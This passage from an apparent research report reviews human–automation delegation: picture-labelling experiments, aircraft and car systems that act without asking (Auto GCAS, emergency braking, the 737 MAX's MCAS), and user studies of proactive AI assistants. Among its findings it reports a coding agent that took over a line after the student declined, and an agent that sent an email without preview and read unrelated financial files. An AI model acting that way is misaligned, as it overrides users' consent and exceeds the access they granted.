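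Thropp and colleagues then assigned 32 other students to a fixed level, either the one with the machine's opinion or the one with the veto. They conclude that people did better with a fixed level than with a choice, and warn that people may not need the kind of control they want. The warning is reasonable, but it relies on comparing two separate experiments. The students with a fixed level also had the machine's help all the time, whereas those who could choose spent about a fifth of their time working alone. Any advantage may therefore have come from the extra help rather than from not having to choose.

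Thropp and colleagues' data also show that people can waste good automation after handing the task over. They measured accuracy with d′ (d prime), which is zero for someone who can't tell targets from non-targets and rises as they get better at it. A machine that is right 90 per cent of the time on both targets and non-targets has a d′ of about 2.6. The students who could veto that machine's answers averaged about 2.3, so their vetoes seem to have done more harm than good.

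Tatasciore and colleagues found that operators who could set the automation's transparency, or how much it told them, used it no more accurately than operators with a fixed setting.

### Who should pass work to whom

The clearest test of delegation compares a person passing work to a machine with a machine passing work to a person. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. Online workers labelled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing each label from a list of ten. Some choices were hard, such as those between similar breeds of dog. Workers earned five cents for each correct answer.

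The AI was an image-recognition network called GoogLeNet Inception v3, which got 77 of the 100 pictures right. It also gave each answer a score that worked as an estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct. The scores averaged 0.769, almost exactly the network's accuracy of 0.77.

One group of 149 people labelled all the pictures themselves. Another 154 knew how accurate the AI was and could click a button to pass any picture to it. They did not see its answer but still earned five cents if it was right. In the reverse arrangement, the AI kept the pictures it was fairly sure about and passed the rest to a person. The cutoff was a confidence score of 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone.

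| Arrangement | Pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could pass pictures to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that passed pictures to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division between the two | 89.9% |

The small gain for people who could delegate was not statistically significant. They would have done better by passing every picture to the AI. When the AI chose which pictures to pass to a person, the result was within three points of the best possible. Almost all of the 146 pairs did better than the AI alone, and only three did worse.

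In this report's terms, the AI passing a picture to a person is a handback that the system decides on. Nobody in the experiment received one. The people in that group labelled all 100 pictures without knowing about the AI, and Fügener and colleagues worked out afterwards what each pair would have scored. In practice, a person who got only the hard pictures might tire or lose interest. The designer also needs to know roughly how good people are to set the dividing line, although the line's exact position made little difference. The pairs averaged above 84 per cent with any line from 0.65 to 0.81.

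### Why people gained so little

A person who doesn't know how the AI will do on a particular picture can follow a simple rule, which is to answer when she is sure and delegate when she isn't. Delegating a picture she would have got wrong can't lower the score. Someone with perfect knowledge of her own mistakes would delegate 28 of the 100 pictures on average, and the AI would get about 18 of those right, which brings the best possible result to 89.9 per cent.

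People might delegate poorly because they don't know the rule, because they don't want to use the AI, or because they can't tell when they are wrong. To separate these explanations, Fügener and colleagues recruited another 453 people and asked them to rate their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every picture they rated below 4. For a third group, the computer delegated those pictures automatically.

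People who delegated as they liked gave the AI 13 per cent of the pictures. Those who had the rule explained to them delegated 34 per cent, almost the same as the 33.5 per cent in the group where the computer enforced it, so people were willing to follow the rule once they knew it. But accuracy rose only from 74.8 per cent with no rule to 76.7 per cent with the rule explained and 77.5 per cent with it enforced. Only the enforced rule was significantly better than no rule, and neither group with the rule did significantly better than the AI alone.

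That leaves self-knowledge, which Fügener and colleagues call "metaknowledge". Among the 59 easier pictures, people were more certain about those that more people got right, and delegated them less often. For the other 41, each of which fewer than 70 per cent of people got right, neither certainty nor delegation was clearly related to difficulty.

People did have some sense, though, of when they were right. When they kept a picture, they were right 87 per cent of the time if they were fully certain and 43 per cent of the time if they were least certain. The rule may also have added so little because the pictures people found hard were often hard for the AI too, and a rule based only on the person's certainty ignores that. By a rough calculation, if people in the enforced group were also right about 87 per cent of the pictures they kept, the AI was right about only 60 per cent of those it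 received.

Fügener and colleagues also conclude that people were not reluctant to use the AI. That is true of the groups with a rule, but it is harder to believe of the 289 people in an experiment they added in 2021. Half of these people saw the correct answer, their own answer and the AI's answer after every picture, but this feedback made no significant difference. With or without it, people got a little over half the pictures right and passed only 12 per cent to the AI, and the typical person passed on one picture. Fügener and colleagues suspect that online workers were more careless during the pandemic. Carelessness would explain the low scores, but it does not so easily explain why people delegated so little, because a careless worker who wanted easy money could have passed everything to the AI.

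Another of the 2021 experiments used blurred pictures, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77 to 54 per cent. People working alone got 48 per cent right, and those who could delegate to the AI got 51 per cent. If the AI had instead passed pictures to people whenever its confidence fell below a suitable threshold, accuracy would have been about 63 per cent. The AI's confidence scores therefore remained useful on pictures harder than those it was trained on, although the researchers found the best threshold by trying different ones on the results.

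### Receiving work from an AI

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what happens when an AI assigns tasks to people. Their AI labelled distorted pictures and was also trained on earlier human answers to predict which pictures people were likely to label correctly. It passed a picture to a person when it predicted that the person had a better chance of labelling it correctly.

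In one experiment, 196 people in three groups each labelled 20 pictures. Two groups got pictures that an AI had chosen to hand over to people, but only one of those groups knew this. The third group got a random selection. The group that knew about the AI was right 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent for the group that didn't know and 67.1 per cent for the group with the random selection.

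Hemmer and colleagues describe this as an improvement in human performance, but people were likely to do well because the AI had picked pictures that suited them. The result for the whole team is a fairer test. Together, the AI and the people who knew about it would have got 80.0 per cent of all the pictures right, against 75.8 per cent for the AI alone. This gain of 4.2 points is much smaller than the ten points in the experiment by Fügener and colleagues.

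People who got the AI's selection were also more satisfied with the task (about 3.6 out of 5, against 3.35) and more confident in their ability. Knowing that an AI had assigned the work made no significant difference to satisfaction or confidence. That is encouraging, but participants were doing a ten-minute task for $1.50. An employee whose software decides every day which cases she may handle could feel differently. Hemmer and colleagues argue that greater confidence caused the better performance and satisfaction. But they measured confidence only after people had labelled the pictures, so people could just as well have been more confident because they had found the task easy.

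### Teaching people to delegate

If poor self-knowledge is the problem, better information might help. In *Enhancing AI Use*, Taudien, Fügener and colleagues had about 560 people make 100 delegation decisions each. Some saw the AI's certainty before each decision, some saw afterwards whether the AI had been right, and others saw both or neither.

| Information about the AI | Pictures passed to the AI | Effective delegation |
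|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 6.9% |
| Whether it was right, shown afterwards | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| Its certainty, shown beforehand | 25.0% | 8.4% |
| Both | 29.2% | 9.6% |

The last column is the share of all decisions in which people made use of the AI's strengths by handing over a picture. Showing people only whether the AI had been right made them delegate less often and less effectively. Showing only its certainty made them delegate more often, but the improvement in effectiveness may have been due to chance. Showing both worked best. Taudien and colleagues suggest that people use the AI's certainty to form an expectation and then use the outcome to decide whether to trust its certainty next time.

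Using both kinds of information well takes practice, since in the appendix to *Enhancing AI Use* the extra benefit of having both is statistically significant only for the second 50 pictures. Even then the gains are modest, because fewer than one decision in ten was an effective delegation in the best condition.

Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) found that explaining how an AI reached its predictions helped people judge their own ability better, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the explanation showed that the AI reasoned differently from the person, which reduced the person's overconfidence.

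General knowledge of AI seems to matter less, although the evidence is mixed. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an experiment with grammar, travel and picture questions, people delegated more if they believed the AI would be right or generally trusted automation. Their AI literacy made no reliable difference. But *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, cites a study in which people with more AI literacy delegated in line with their own assessments.

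### Competence and authority

Every picture in these experiments has a known correct label, and a wrong answer costs a few cents at most. The researchers can therefore say exactly who should have labelled each picture. For the same reasons, the results are about competence and don't settle who has the authority to decide.

A photograph contains nearly everything the AI needs to label it, so the AI's confidence score usually reflects how unsure it is. The translator's agent doesn't know about her phone call, so it can be very sure that a bill is due and would send the invoice even if it referred every uncertain case to her. Even if it knew about the call, there would be no answer key for whether she would rather keep her promise or get paid this month.

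Some people in the picture experiments may have wanted to keep decisions for themselves. When the computer automatically passed every picture they rated below full certainty to the AI, people reported more certainty than the difficulty of the pictures seemed to justify. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some overstated their certainty to keep pictures away from the AI. If so, they gave up a little money to decide for themselves.

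The people in these experiments also made 100 small, separate choices and could change their approach after any of them. Someone who delegates to an agent often hands over a long piece of work at once. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that longer runs give the user fewer opportunities to intervene, so the result depends more on her first instructions and later checks. If she misjudges what to hand over, she may not find out until the agent has acted on that mistake many times.

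## Field records of aircraft and cars that act without asking

In the picture experiments, giving a task to the wrong party cost a few cents. Some aircraft and cars already take control from people without asking, and a mistaken takeover can kill people. Their field record covers far more miles and years than any laboratory could simulate.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up or concentrated too long on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into terrain. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent these crashes.

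The system combines the aircraft's position and motion with a digital terrain map. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment. As long as that path clears the ground by a set margin, the system does nothing. When the margin is about to disappear, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and then returns the controls. It doesn't need to estimate whether the pilot is overloaded or conscious, and that estimate is what made the brain-driven systems so difficult to build.

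Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so they would want to turn off a system that ruined their manoeuvres by pulling up too early. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" above preventing collisions, and accepted failing to prevent some crashes to avoid needless interventions. Air Combat Command's rule is that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. In practice, it activates only after an attentive pilot would already have pulled up. According to Defence Blog, the system works without any action from the pilot, who can override it.

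The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. That is the latest official total, but it is old. On its page *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin, which developed the F-16 version with the Air Force and NASA, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved since late 2014.

A save is more convincing when the pilot was less likely to have recovered without the system. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 before the system pulled it up. An unconscious pilot can't answer a request for permission, so the case for acting without asking is about as strong as it could be. A disoriented pilot might still have recovered in time. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 that finished its recovery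 about 2,600 feet above the ground. It was the only completely confirmed save of a stealth fighter, although the system was also involved in two other F-22 incidents.

A count of saves also leaves out needless pull-ups and crashes the system failed to prevent, and both organisations have reasons to want the programme to look good. Still, the US Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. This suggests a second operator finds the record convincing, though it isn't an independent test.

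### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to detect an imminent collision. The car normally warns the driver first and brakes if the driver doesn't respond or doesn't brake hard enough.

The largest study of automatic emergency braking comes from a partnership, run by MITRE, in which carmakers and the US government share data. It covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) reports that vehicles with automatic braking had 49 per cent fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle ahead. Business Wire reports reductions of 46 per cent for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for those from 2021 to 2023. The version that detects pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians,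 cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9 per cent.

Drivers were not assigned these cars at random, so those who bought automatic braking may drive more carefully, and their cars may have other safety equipment. A smaller study, *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018), shows how much these differences can matter. It compared severe crashes among General Motors cars of the same models with different equipment. Severe crashes were those that set off the car's automatic call for help, usually because an airbag had opened or the impact had changed the car's speed sharply. The last column of the table is the total crash rate minus the frontal rate.

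| Equipment | Vehicles | Frontal crashes per million miles | Other crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither warning nor braking | 172,755 | 0.158 | 0.145 |
| Warning only | 212,096 | 0.160 | 0.154 |
| Warning and automatic braking | 51,680 | 0.141 | 0.110 |

Cars with automatic braking had 11 per cent fewer frontal crashes than cars with neither system. But they also had 24 per cent fewer crashes of other kinds, which a system that brakes for obstacles ahead should hardly affect. Something else about the cars or their owners probably made them safer. The difference in frontal crashes could also be due to chance, since the group with automatic braking had only 96 frontal crashes.

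Only about a quarter of severe frontal crashes are the kind these systems could prevent, so Flannagan and colleagues calculate that an 11 per cent reduction overall would mean a reduction of about 45 per cent in those crashes. This is close to the larger study's result, but it assumes that automatic braking caused the entire reduction. The larger study is better evidence because it includes far too many crashes for chance to explain the result, and differences between drivers would have to be very large to account for a halving.

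The middle row of the table covers cars that only warn, which leaves the decision to the driver. They had about as many frontal crashes as cars with neither system. That fits the idea that some drivers can't respond in time, but the evidence is weak because the warning-only cars used just a camera, while those with automatic braking also had radar.

#### Braking for no reason

Needless braking by cars is harder to count, because a car records that it braked but not whether it needed to. Flannagan and colleagues' main study followed 1,021 Cadillacs from the 2015 model year for nearly 12 million miles. The emergency systems activated 1,237 times, or about once every 10,000 miles. In more than a fifth of these activations, the system added braking force for a driver who was already braking hard.

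Most activations were so slight that the driver may have noticed only the warning. Just 30 per cent happened above 10 miles per hour and lasted at least 0.16 seconds, or about one every 32,000 miles. If all of these had been false, an average driver would have experienced one roughly every two and a half years. The true rate of false activations must have been lower, but it could be higher in other cars or in newer systems that brake harder and at higher speeds.

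Flannagan and colleagues also looked for places where cars had braked more than once, since a bridge or a road sign might repeatedly fool the sensors. They found 55, mostly driveways and car parks, and at each one the same car had braked every time. Drivers seemed content with the system and kept it fully on for 96 per cent of driving time.

Some false activations cause harm. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has investigated unprompted braking in an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. The agency had received 475 reports, including three crashes that injured eight people. That is about one report for every 620 vehicles, but the actual rate of false activations may differ because many drivers never complain and some complaints may be mistaken.

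#### The US rule

In May 2024, NHTSA adopted a standard that would require automatic braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 miles per hour, and the system would have to operate at up to about 90. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

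eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* also limits needless braking. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, which can register on radar as an obstacle. The system fails if it slows the car by at least 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) more than the driver's own braking would. The standard also requires a warning light for malfunctions and bars carmakers from fitting a general off switch, with exceptions for uses such as police cars and towing.

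In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA refused carmakers' request for permission to fit a switch that turns off automatic emergency braking. The government would thus authorise the takeover on every driver's behalf. A driver can usually cancel a particular brake application by pressing the accelerator, but could not turn the system off.

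The carmakers' trade association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. On 24 November 2026, the regulator proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031, but the 2029 deadline stands until the change is final. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, almost all new light vehicles already have automatic braking, but current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The regulator is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

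The two sides are partly arguing about different systems. The 49 per cent reduction comes from cars already on the road, which carmakers didn't design to meet the new standard. It is good evidence for keeping automatic braking, but weaker evidence of how often a system that must stop a car travelling at 62 miles per hour will brake unnecessarily.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, also acted without the pilot's approval. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was very high. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. The system moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only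 one on each flight.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. In its final report a year later, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the sensor MCAS was using read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down although the aircraft's angle was normal. The captain could raise the nose again with a switch on his control column, but MCAS could restart five seconds after he released it. He did this more than 20 times before he handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too small to prevent the final dive.

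A different crew had flown the same aircraft the previous day with the same faulty sensor. They used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. But they didn't fully record what had happened, so the next crew didn't know about the fault or the remedy.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people, after one of its sensors also gave a false reading. By then, Boeing had told airlines how to stop an unwanted nose-down movement, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had ordered them to add the procedure to their manuals. The crew switched off the tail motor with the cutout switches, but then had to move the tail with a hand wheel, which was too stiff to turn at the speed they were flying. The flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

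Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributes the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause, but objected that the report included too little about how the crew had managed engine thrust and trim.

All three decisions went wrong to some degree. MCAS proposed the wrong action because it relied on one sensor without checking the other. Boeing had given MCAS standing authorisation to act, but the Lion Air pilots' manuals and training didn't explain the system. The Indonesian investigators concluded that this made it harder for the pilots to respond properly.

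The third decision, stopping the machine, was the difference between the fatal Lion Air flight and the one the day before. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and use the existing procedure. In 2019, the US safety board pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests of an unwanted MCAS activation had not reproduced a failed sensor. The real crews also faced a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude, which made the problem much harder to identify.

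A request for consent might have prevented the crashes, since a pilot in a normal climb has no reason to agree to push the nose down. But MCAS was meant to adjust the aircraft's handling from moment to moment, which it couldn't have done if it had to wait for an answer each time. Boeing instead made MCAS compare both angle-of-attack sensors, act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never push harder than the pilot can counter with the control column. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the changes in November 2020, along with new training for pilots.

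### The conditions compared

| | Auto GCAS | Automatic braking | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available for asking | Almost none | Almost none once the driver has missed the warning | Enough in the accidents, since there was no emergency until MCAS acted |
| Action | One pull-up, then a handback | Braking, usually for less than a second | Pushing the nose down, with no limit on repeats |
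| Trigger | Predicted path compared with a terrain map | Radar, cameras or both, with some false alarms | One sensor |
| Stopping it | Pilot can override | Usually by pressing the accelerator | One switch paused it, two others cut power to the tail motor |
| Disclosure | Pilots know about it | Drivers get warnings and a malfunction light | Missing from pilots' manuals before the first crash |

Inagaki's argument for giving the machine authority when time is short fits the systems in the first two columns well. Neither can wait for an answer, and the person has usually had a chance to act first. Their takeovers are also too brief and rare to cause much of the out-of-the-loop problem. Flannagan and colleagues think drivers are unlikely to come to rely on automatic braking, since it never activated in 44 per cent of the Cadillacs during the study.

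MCAS was so dangerous because it acted on an unreliable trigger repeatedly. The Hondas also braked on false alarms, and a few people got hurt, but a car that brakes once for nothing usually just slows down. MCAS moved the tail again every time the pilot corrected it, and each movement took the tail further from where it should have been unless the pilot had fully reversed the previous one.

These records can't show how much each condition mattered. The original MCAS was worse than the other two systems in nearly every row of the table, and Boeing then changed the sensors, the limits and the training together, so the later record of the 737 MAX can't isolate the effect of each condition either. In these records, taking over without asking has worked where the action was narrow and brief and there was no time to ask.

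## User studies of AI assistants that act unasked

Taking over without asking has worked in aircraft and cars, but under conditions that an AI assistant in an office rarely meets. The assistant usually has time to ask, and the work it might take over is often long and open-ended. Researchers have recently run experiments, mostly with programmers and students, in which a language-model assistant takes the initiative.

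### Whether people get more done

Programming suits these experiments because the assistant can read the code and automatic tests can show whether the finished program works. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a chat assistant that offers suggestions unasked. It waited until the programmer had been idle for five seconds, left at least 20 seconds between offers, and responded at once when a program ran into an error. Each suggestion appeared in the chat panel as a one-line summary, which the programmer could open, copy or delete. The assistant changed no code by itself, so this is consent-based handover.

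Sixty-five students each coded for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one of three versions of the proactive assistant. The standard version worked as described above. The second also previewed how a suggestion would change the code. The third, which Chen and colleagues call persistent, waited 5 seconds between offers instead of 20 and gave five suggestions at a time instead of three.

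| Version | Increase in the share of tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | 12% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant, but the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The persistent version seems to have helped about as much as the one with previews, but far fewer students liked it. A company that tracked only completed work would not notice that the persistent version annoyed users.

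It isn't clear that the assistant's initiative caused the increases. The ordinary assistant couldn't see the students' code, so they had to paste it in or describe it. One student called it "pretty useless because it didn't have any of the context". The proactive versions also had a button for requesting suggestions, which students pressed about two or three times per task, so they asked for some of the help. An assistant that could read the code but waited for a request might have done nearly as well.

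*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a programming assistant, all using the same model with the same instructions. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, with up to 30 minutes for each. One version responded only to requests. Another could also send messages and edit the code unasked. The third could do the same, but also had its own visible cursor, a bubble describing what it was doing, and conversations attached to particular lines of code.

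The students finished 50 of the 54 programs in an average of just under 17 minutes, and the time didn't differ significantly between versions. With only 18 people, the study could have missed a moderate time saving. Pu and colleagues still conclude that the proactive versions made people more efficient, partly because students said so and partly because they dealt with each response faster, in about 19 seconds with either proactive version compared with about 35 with the version that waited for requests.

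That difference may not mean much. Many of the unasked messages only acknowledged a finished piece of code and offered more help, which doesn't take long to read. People may also have been quick because they weren't reading carefully. The statistical test treated 857 exchanges as independent, although they came from 18 people, so it overstates how certain the result is.

### When to interrupt

The students in the same experiment found the proactive versions much more disruptive. On a seven-point scale, they rated disruption at 1.6 for the version that waited for requests, 4.6 for the invisible agent and 3.8 for the visible one. Pu and colleagues say that making the agent visible reduced disruption, but the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant.

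The agent took the initiative 398 times. Students used its action or replied in 53 per cent of cases, and ignored or didn't notice it in 35 per cent. The other 12 per cent were disruptions, in which students stopped to deal with the agent's action, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each disruption does, as Horvitz's rule implies, and the experiment didn't measure that.

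The agent did best when it stepped in after the student had finished something. Students engaged with it 67 per cent of the time after running their program and 73 per cent of the time after changing several lines at once. It did worse when it treated inactivity as a sign that the student had attention to spare. Students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard, and wanted to try the problem themselves before getting help. The talking "computer partner" of the 1990s had the same problem.

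Chen's assistant also made its offers during pauses, after only five seconds, and most students liked the standard version. This may be because a one-line summary in a side panel is easier to ignore than an agent that edits the code someone is thinking about. If so, bad timing matters less for an agent that only makes offers than for one that acts. Neither experiment tested this directly, and the two assistants differed in many other ways.

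The rate of disruption also varied with the kind of work. Debugging accounted for 26 per cent of exchanges with the assistant but 7 per cent of disruptions, probably because a failed program gives the agent something definite to respond to. Writing new code accounted for 38 per cent of exchanges and a third of disruptions, so disruptions were slightly less frequent than average, although Pu and colleagues warn against interrupting people then because of that one-third share. Well over half of the disruptions happened during planning, reading and tidying code, which together made up about 30 per cent of exchanges.

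Asking at the right time doesn't help if the agent ignores the answer. One student recalled the agent asking which of them should write a line of code. The student said "I'll write it", and the agent replied "Great, I'll do it" and wrote the line. The student found this funny and rather human, but the agent had asked for consent and then taken over despite the refusal.

### Threats to competence

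People may dislike unasked help even when it comes at a convenient moment. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) draws on management research about colleagues who help each other. Requested help fits the usual exchange of favours, but unrequested help, whether the colleague offers it or just provides it, can make people feel less independent and less competent.

In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by having 92 people read a scenario about writing code for a new feature. In both versions, the reader notices that the work is taking longer than usual. In one, the reader asks an agent called CoCreator to take over. In the other, CoCreator says it has noticed that the reader is slow and offers to take over. Either way, the reader has to type "yes" to hand over the task.

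People who imagined asking for help rated their satisfaction with the agent at 4.2 out of 7, against 3.1 for those who imagined the unasked offer. The second group also reported more loss of confidence in their own competence (4.2 against 3.5). The difference in loss of confidence falls just short of significance in a simple comparison of averages, but is significant once Diebel and colleagues adjust for age, programming habits and other characteristics.

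The scenarios differ in more than who starts, because CoCreator comments on the reader's slowness only when it makes the offer. Such a comment from a colleague would annoy many people. Sauer's participants likewise reacted badly to a system that stepped in when their performance dropped. Readers might have responded better if CoCreator had said "I can write this part if you'd like."

The two readers also have different reasons for not reviewing the finished code. The one who asks for help chooses not to, while CoCreator tells the other that they won't be able to. Some of the dissatisfaction may therefore be about losing the chance to stop a mistake.

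Hurt confidence explains little of the reaction. The unasked offer lowered people's intention to use the agent by 1.64 points, and by 1.41 points after the researchers accounted for the loss of confidence, so about six-sevenths of the effect must have come from something else.

In related experiments in Diebel's 2026 thesis, *Facets of Human–AI Collaboration*, the negative effect of unasked offers was absent among people who knew little about AI and grew with their knowledge. Familiarity with AI therefore may not make such offers more welcome. Participants rated their own knowledge, including whether they were the expert among their friends, so those who scored highest may also have had the most pride at stake.

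The agent's ability also matters. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) studied 199 software developers and found that unasked help threatened their self-image only when the agent was more competent than they were. If that holds outside the experiment, better models will make unasked help more useful but also more threatening. One of Pu's students, working with a model from 2023, already felt that the AI was "kind of ahead of you".

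Goutier, Diebel and colleagues found a stronger effect in tasks that people see as part of who they are (*Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, 2024). The translator might welcome an agent's offer to chase her invoices, but not an offer to translate.

*Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation* (Adam, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) found that people felt more threatened and were less willing to accept the handover when an AI agent offered to take over a task than when they had asked it to. Both effects were weaker when people felt they would have a lot of control after delegating. Diebel's thesis appears to describe the same study.

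The power to stop or reverse an agent can limit the damage from its mistakes, and may therefore also make people more willing to hand over work. Since CoCreator ruled out any later check, people probably reacted to it more strongly than they would to an agent whose work they could review.

### A planning agent over two weeks

An assistant that people use every day has to take the initiative repeatedly. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) gave 12 graduate students an agent called PITCH for 14 days. It asked them each morning what they planned to do and each evening how those plans had gone. PITCH started conversations but didn't take over any of the work.

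The researchers collected 336 conversations, one for every scheduled check-in. Students accepted some of PITCH's suggestions, negotiated over others and corrected its assumptions, and at times they resisted or stopped engaging. These responses were more varied than the yes or no that a typical consent prompt allows. For example, when the translator's agent offers to send an invoice, the most useful answer might be "yes, but not until January".

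PITCH caused some of the difficulties by moving the conversation on too early, sticking rigidly to its approach and promising more than it could deliver. Abbas and colleagues set out to describe how people talk to such an agent and had no comparison group that started its own planning sessions, so their study can't show whether the agent's initiative was useful.

### Regret over an email

An agent that has accepted a task can still do something the user didn't want. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Twenty computer science undergraduates used it for five everyday tasks, with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each task on five-point scales.

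The tasks differed in how private the information was, how much was at stake, and whether the researchers considered the outcome reversible.

| Task | Privacy | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
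| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to ask first significantly more in the email task than in any other, and they trusted it significantly less there than in any other task except scheduling. High stakes alone don't explain this, since the wish to be asked was weakest in the assignment task, where a mistake could affect a grade. Privacy doesn't explain it either, because the researchers rated both tasks as moderately private.

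The two tasks also have the same rating for reversibility, but that rating is misleading. For the assignment, the agent only pointed to a file, and the student could check it before submitting anything. The email task was the only one in which the agent itself did something irreversible. It was also the only one that affected another person, and it always came second. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences. Their result mainly shows that students wanted more control over an agent that acts than over one that advises.

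The researchers call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning that users regret an action they wouldn't have authorised, even though the agent did it competently. They had no rating scale for regret and inferred it from written comments. All 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw had sent the email without confirmation, and 18 wanted a preview. However, the question had asked the students to name the most confusing or risky part of the task.

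It's also doubtful that OpenClaw exceeded its authority. The task was to have an email written and sent. One student admitted telling the agent to send it, but still thought it should have waited for a review, with an approval prompt before the final step like the fire button in one mode of the Aegis system. People can authorise a whole task and still expect to decide on its last, irreversible action.

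Other complaints are better examples of overstepping. Eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file while planning their schedule, and several were concerned that it had read unrelated financial documents while looking for the deadline. These actions did little harm, but the request didn't clearly call for them.

The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the regret may have been about the output. Most students considered the text adequate or good, which suggests that the missing preview bothered them more. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving half the participants an agent that shows the email before sending it. Pochampally and colleagues propose this kind of comparison as future work.

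### Workload, awareness and trust

The new studies give only limited support to the older finding that user control can add to people's workload. Some students in Pu's study said that having to ask for everything took more effort, but they didn't spend significantly longer expressing their requests. Chen and colleagues measured tests passed and preferences, not workload. Students in the OpenClaw study rated how much supervision each task needed, but their ratings didn't differ significantly between tasks, and the study had no other arrangement to compare them with.

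These studies seldom measure situation awareness, and those that do use people's own ratings instead of a test like SAGAT. The students in Pu's study rated their awareness of what the assistant was doing at 6.6 out of 7 when it waited for requests, 5.4 with the visible agent and 4.2 with the invisible one. Only the difference between the first and last was significant. That difference fits the older finding that people lose track of automation that acts by itself.

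Several students also worried that they no longer understood their own programs, and half of the 18 had shifted towards watching and reviewing the agent's work. The researchers didn't test the students' understanding, but they could have switched off the assistant at the end and asked the students to fix a fault, much as Endsley and Kiris made their expert system fail.
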